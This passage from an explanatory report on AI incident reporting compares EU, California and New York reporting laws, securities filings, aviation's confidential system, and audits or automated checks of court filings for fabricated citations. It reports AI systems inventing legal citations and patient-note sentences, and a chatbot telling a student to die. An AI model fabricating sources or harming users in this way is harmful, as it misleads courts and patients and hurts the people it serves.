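|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Makers of the most capable general-purpose models: serious incidents | Without undue delay, to the EU's AI Office | No duty to publish | In force since August 2025 |
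| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Makers of high-risk systems: serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, to national authorities | No duty to publish | In force since August 2026, but with little to cover yet |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models: critical safety incidents | 15 days, to the state, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Anonymized yearly summary from January 2027 | In force since January 2026 |
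| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models: safety incidents | 72 hours, to the state | No duty to publish | Starts 1 January 2027 |

Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the law firm Cooley, and the National Law Review notes that this year's changes to the Act left the article's timetable unchanged. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says the European Commission has published a reporting template and doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

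Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that assesses people's credit. An incident is serious if it leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of fundamental-rights law. The maker must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if somebody died and two if it disrupted critical infrastructure. For AI in medical devices, the article requires reports only of rights breaches, so a missed tumor would have to be revealed through the separate rules on devices.

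Article 73's reporting duty has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably produces few reports. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that define high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Until those rules apply, it is hard to see which systems the duty covers.

Some systems may never have to comply. The Act will apply to a lender's credit-scoring system already on the market before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

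California's law lets both developers and members of the public report incidents, according to a summary by the California Legislature. But the law exempts these reports from the state's public records law, so journalists can't obtain them by request. Instead, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymized and aggregated information. The first is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

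New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, the law firm Davis Polk reports. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* contrasts the act's 72-hour reporting deadline with California's 15 days. New York's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules and enforce them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

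Both state laws apply to only a handful of developers and cover only extreme events, which Mengesha and colleagues list as catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control. Neither law would cover an AI-invented citation in a lawyer's filing or a wrongful arrest after a false facial recognition match.

### Reports that stop with the regulator

Suppose companies hold records of 1,000 AI failures, and the press reports 50 of them. A new law then makes the companies send 900 of the records to a regulator, which publishes nothing. The regulator now has 90% of the records, but the public still knows of only 50 failures.

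The public may still benefit. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviews incident reporting in nine American industries and cites a study of laws that make companies report data breaches to state attorneys general. The laws reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly by deterring careless practices. Complaints are also a selected record, but there is no obvious reason these laws would make victims less willing to complain.

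Secret reports can't correct the public record, though. A hospital can't learn from a failure at another hospital that it never hears about, and researchers can't check which failures the press overlooked. California's summary could help a little. If it counted 40 incidents and the press had covered 10 of them, the public would have heard of a quarter of the incidents the state knew about. In Europe, the AI Office must publish its decisions against companies that break the rules and name the companies, so an incident that leads to such a decision will become public, but one that a company handled lawfully may not.

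Mandatory reporting is also biased, because companies report what the legal definition covers and may read it narrowly. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies failed to report thefts even when hackers had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw a 13.1% fall in complaints about data breaches. Carmakers under investigation by the US road safety regulator denied that faults were related to safety, and one of them later recalled cars for the same faults.

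Reporting requirements can duplicate paperwork. Wei and Heim cite a count of at least 45 requirements to report cyber incidents across 22 federal agencies. A worse problem is that companies afraid of lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records, so a law that improves disclosure could weaken recording. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that companies keep activity logs, documentation of the system and details of the tools it used, and give them to investigators on request. These logs would make it easier to attribute a failure to AI, but they can contain users' private information.

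### What companies tell investors

Securities filings are a useful test of mandatory disclosure because the public can read them. In a November 2026 study, Allmendinger and colleagues merged three incident databases into 9,001 distinct incidents and collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They used a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to sort the incidents and the risks described in the filings into the same 24 types. Its labels closely matched a human coder's on samples of each.

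For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had made filings both before and after the event, so the researchers could check whether the filings mentioned that type of risk. In November 2024, for example, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. In another incident, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Filings by Alphabet, Google's parent company, covered the type of risk in the first incident but not the second.

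| When the company disclosed that type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the incident and after it | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies had not disclosed the type of risk beforehand in 1,049 cases (55%). In most of those cases, the next regular filing didn't mention it either.

Disclosure appears to have improved. The share of incidents with no mention in company filings before or after fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But much of this may be standard wording. The share of S&P 500 companies that name AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, while only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company to revise its warning to refer to the incident. Disclosure has hardly improved for harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Since the start of 2024, filings have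 not mentioned the type of risk in 67 of 70 such incidents.

The study starts from incidents that were already public, mostly through the news, so it can't show whether companies disclose failures that the press missed. It also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Even when the researchers loosened their already lenient test to count a mention of any AI harm, 26% of incidents had no such mention.

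### Aviation's confidential reports

A pilot who takes a wrong turn on a runway and harms nobody has little reason to tell an agency that can punish pilots. Since 1975, the Aviation Safety Reporting System has given American aviation workers a safer way to report such mistakes. NASA, which has no power over airlines, runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes details that could identify whoever filed the report, and the FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone, with certain exceptions.

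The system has received more than two million reports, and Wei and Heim credit it with revealing information that no other source had. Much of its value comes from reports of near misses, which mandatory systems usually leave out. In one hospital study they cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm.

A similar system for AI could collect reports of invented cases that junior lawyers delete before filing briefs, or made-up sentences that nurses remove from patients' notes. Almost none of these errors now become public, although reports of them could show which tools invent material and how people catch it.

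Like reports on medical devices, these two million can't show how often mistakes happen, because nobody counts the people who choose not to report. Several people may also report the same event, and outsiders will struggle to spot the duplicates without identifying details. Even the protection can skew the reports, since a pilot has more reason to report a mistake if they suspect a controller saw it.

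The main drawback is weaker accountability, because the regulator gives up some of its power to punish and readers may learn what went wrong without learning which company was responsible. The system also depends on trust, which is hard to reproduce elsewhere. NASA runs a similar system for railroads, but only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

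Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing to report incidents. Developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. The FAA runs some of its other voluntary programs with labor unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. Legal protection might help, since 72% of physicians in one survey said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers couldn't obtain the reports for lawsuits.

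### Combining the routes

Wei and Heim describe seven choices that designers of a reporting system face, including who reports, whether reporting is compulsory, who learns the reporter's name and what happens after a report. They mainly argue that learning from failures and punishing them call for opposite choices, so a country may need separate systems. For example, a regulator could require reports of severe harm, while a body without the power to punish could collect reports of near misses. They haven't compared the costs and benefits, and they accept that other methods might work better.

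Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has published a more definite plan by Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase. CSET's *Explainer for “An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting”* summarizes it. Companies would have to report certain incidents, people could voluntarily report others, and the public would have an easy way to report too. All reports would use a standard classification, and an independent agency would investigate significant incidents, as safety boards do in transport.

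Some evidence suggests that several sources together can produce a nearly complete record. The longer 2025 version of Wei and Heim's paper cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed, and air traffic staff supplied 7% of the total.

But a bird strike often leaves a dent or remains for somebody to find. Many AI failures leave no such evidence, and all three kinds of report in CSET's plan depend on someone noticing a problem. The plan would help more failures pass the disclosure and capture filters, but no reporting form would have revealed the sepsis cases for which Epic's model failed to raise an alert. CSET also recommends exploring automated data collection, but for extracting information from incident reports rather than finding unreported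 failures.

### A random audit of court filings

An audit looks for failures directly, as the check of 2.5 million medical papers did for invented references. Checking a random sample of court filings that cite cases could do the same for courts.

Suppose one filing in 500 contains a fabricated citation. A sample of 5,000 should then include about ten such filings, though chance could make the number higher or lower. If auditors found ten, the true rate would probably lie between about one in 1,000 and one in 280 (the 95% confidence interval). Quadrupling the sample would make the estimate about twice as precise.

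Nobody seems to have published the cost of such an audit, so this is a rough estimate. If each filing cites 20 cases, there are 100,000 citations to check. At one minute each, that is almost 1,700 hours of work, or about $83,000 at $50 an hour. If software with access to a full legal database checked the citations first and flagged 5% of them, people would have 5,000 to check. At six minutes each, their work would cost about $25,000.

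Access to court opinions could cost more than the labor. Because CourtListener is incomplete, auditors would have to look up about a tenth of the citations, or 10,000, elsewhere. At the top commercial price of $100 a search, those lookups would cost $1 million. Auditors would therefore need a flat-rate subscription or help from a legal publisher.

Checking whether each case supports the lawyer's argument would take 25,000 hours for the full sample, at 15 minutes per citation, and cost $1.25 million. Checking a random tenth of the filings would cost $125,000 and could still give a useful estimate, because misstated holdings are probably more common than invented cases.

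Auditors could also check whether a judge had written about each fabricated citation they found, which would give the first direct estimate of the fraction reported. Ten filings with fabricated citations would be too few, because if a judge had written about one of them, the 95% interval would run from less than 1% to about 45%. Finding 100 would take a sample of about 50,000 filings, unless auditors included more of the filings most likely to contain fakes and adjusted the results to account for this.

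Audits have nearly the opposite bias from news reports. They are good at measuring common errors that someone can check against a source, but they easily miss rare disasters. If a failure happens once in 100,000 filings, a random sample of 5,000 filings has about a 95% chance of containing no example of it. Auditors also can't examine sealed documents and may not be able to get some paper files.

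Publishing an audit can also prompt repairs. Allmendinger and colleagues cite AI companies that narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made them public. The same approach could work for facial recognition. Auditors would take a random sample of arrests that followed a match and look for independent evidence that the police had the right person.

### Checking citations as they are filed

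Courts could also check every filing when it arrives. Liu and colleagues suggest that software could flag doubtful citations at or before filing, much as new AI tools in Los Angeles County screen requests for default judgments. So far the researchers have tested citation checkers on excerpts from briefs, not in a working court.

The best checker found every nonexistent case in those tests, but false alarms would be a serious problem because most filings contain no fakes. The table below again assumes 5,000 filings with 20 citations each, and a fabricated case in ten of the filings. It also assumes that the software catches all ten.

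| False alarms among genuine citations | Filings flagged by mistake | Share of flagged filings with a fake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 910 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 10 | 50% |

If software wrongly flags 1% of genuine citations, a filing with 20 of them has about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. Gaps in the database matter even more. If CourtListener's missing tenth were spread evenly, software that relied on it alone would flag almost nine in ten such filings.

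Wider access to court opinions would therefore help more than a slightly better model would. Canada's free service, CanLII, has most of the country's court opinions, so judges can reasonably expect even people without lawyers to look up a case. But CanLII doesn't allow automated searches, according to Liu and colleagues, which rules out the easiest kind of check.

Courts could reduce the harm from false alarms by giving the filer a day or two to correct a flagged citation or show where the case appears. The court would need a link or a page from a recognized publisher, not just a copy of the text, since Mata's lawyers answered a similar request with excerpts that ChatGPT had written. Some flags would reveal ordinary typing errors, which are also worth fixing.

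The burden would still fall unevenly. Software is more likely to flag an obscure or unpublished opinion, and a pro se litigant without a subscription would find it harder to prove the case exists. Litigants may also assume a citation that passes the check is safe to use, even if the case doesn't support their argument.

Automatic checks could even make the public record less complete. If a litigant corrects an invented citation before a judge sees it, there is no ruling for Charlotin to list. The count would fall while people still relied on chatbots that invent cases. Courts could avoid this by publishing how many filings they checked, how many the software flagged, and how many of the flagged citations were fabricated. The number of filings checked would provide a denominator, which a list of rulings cannot.
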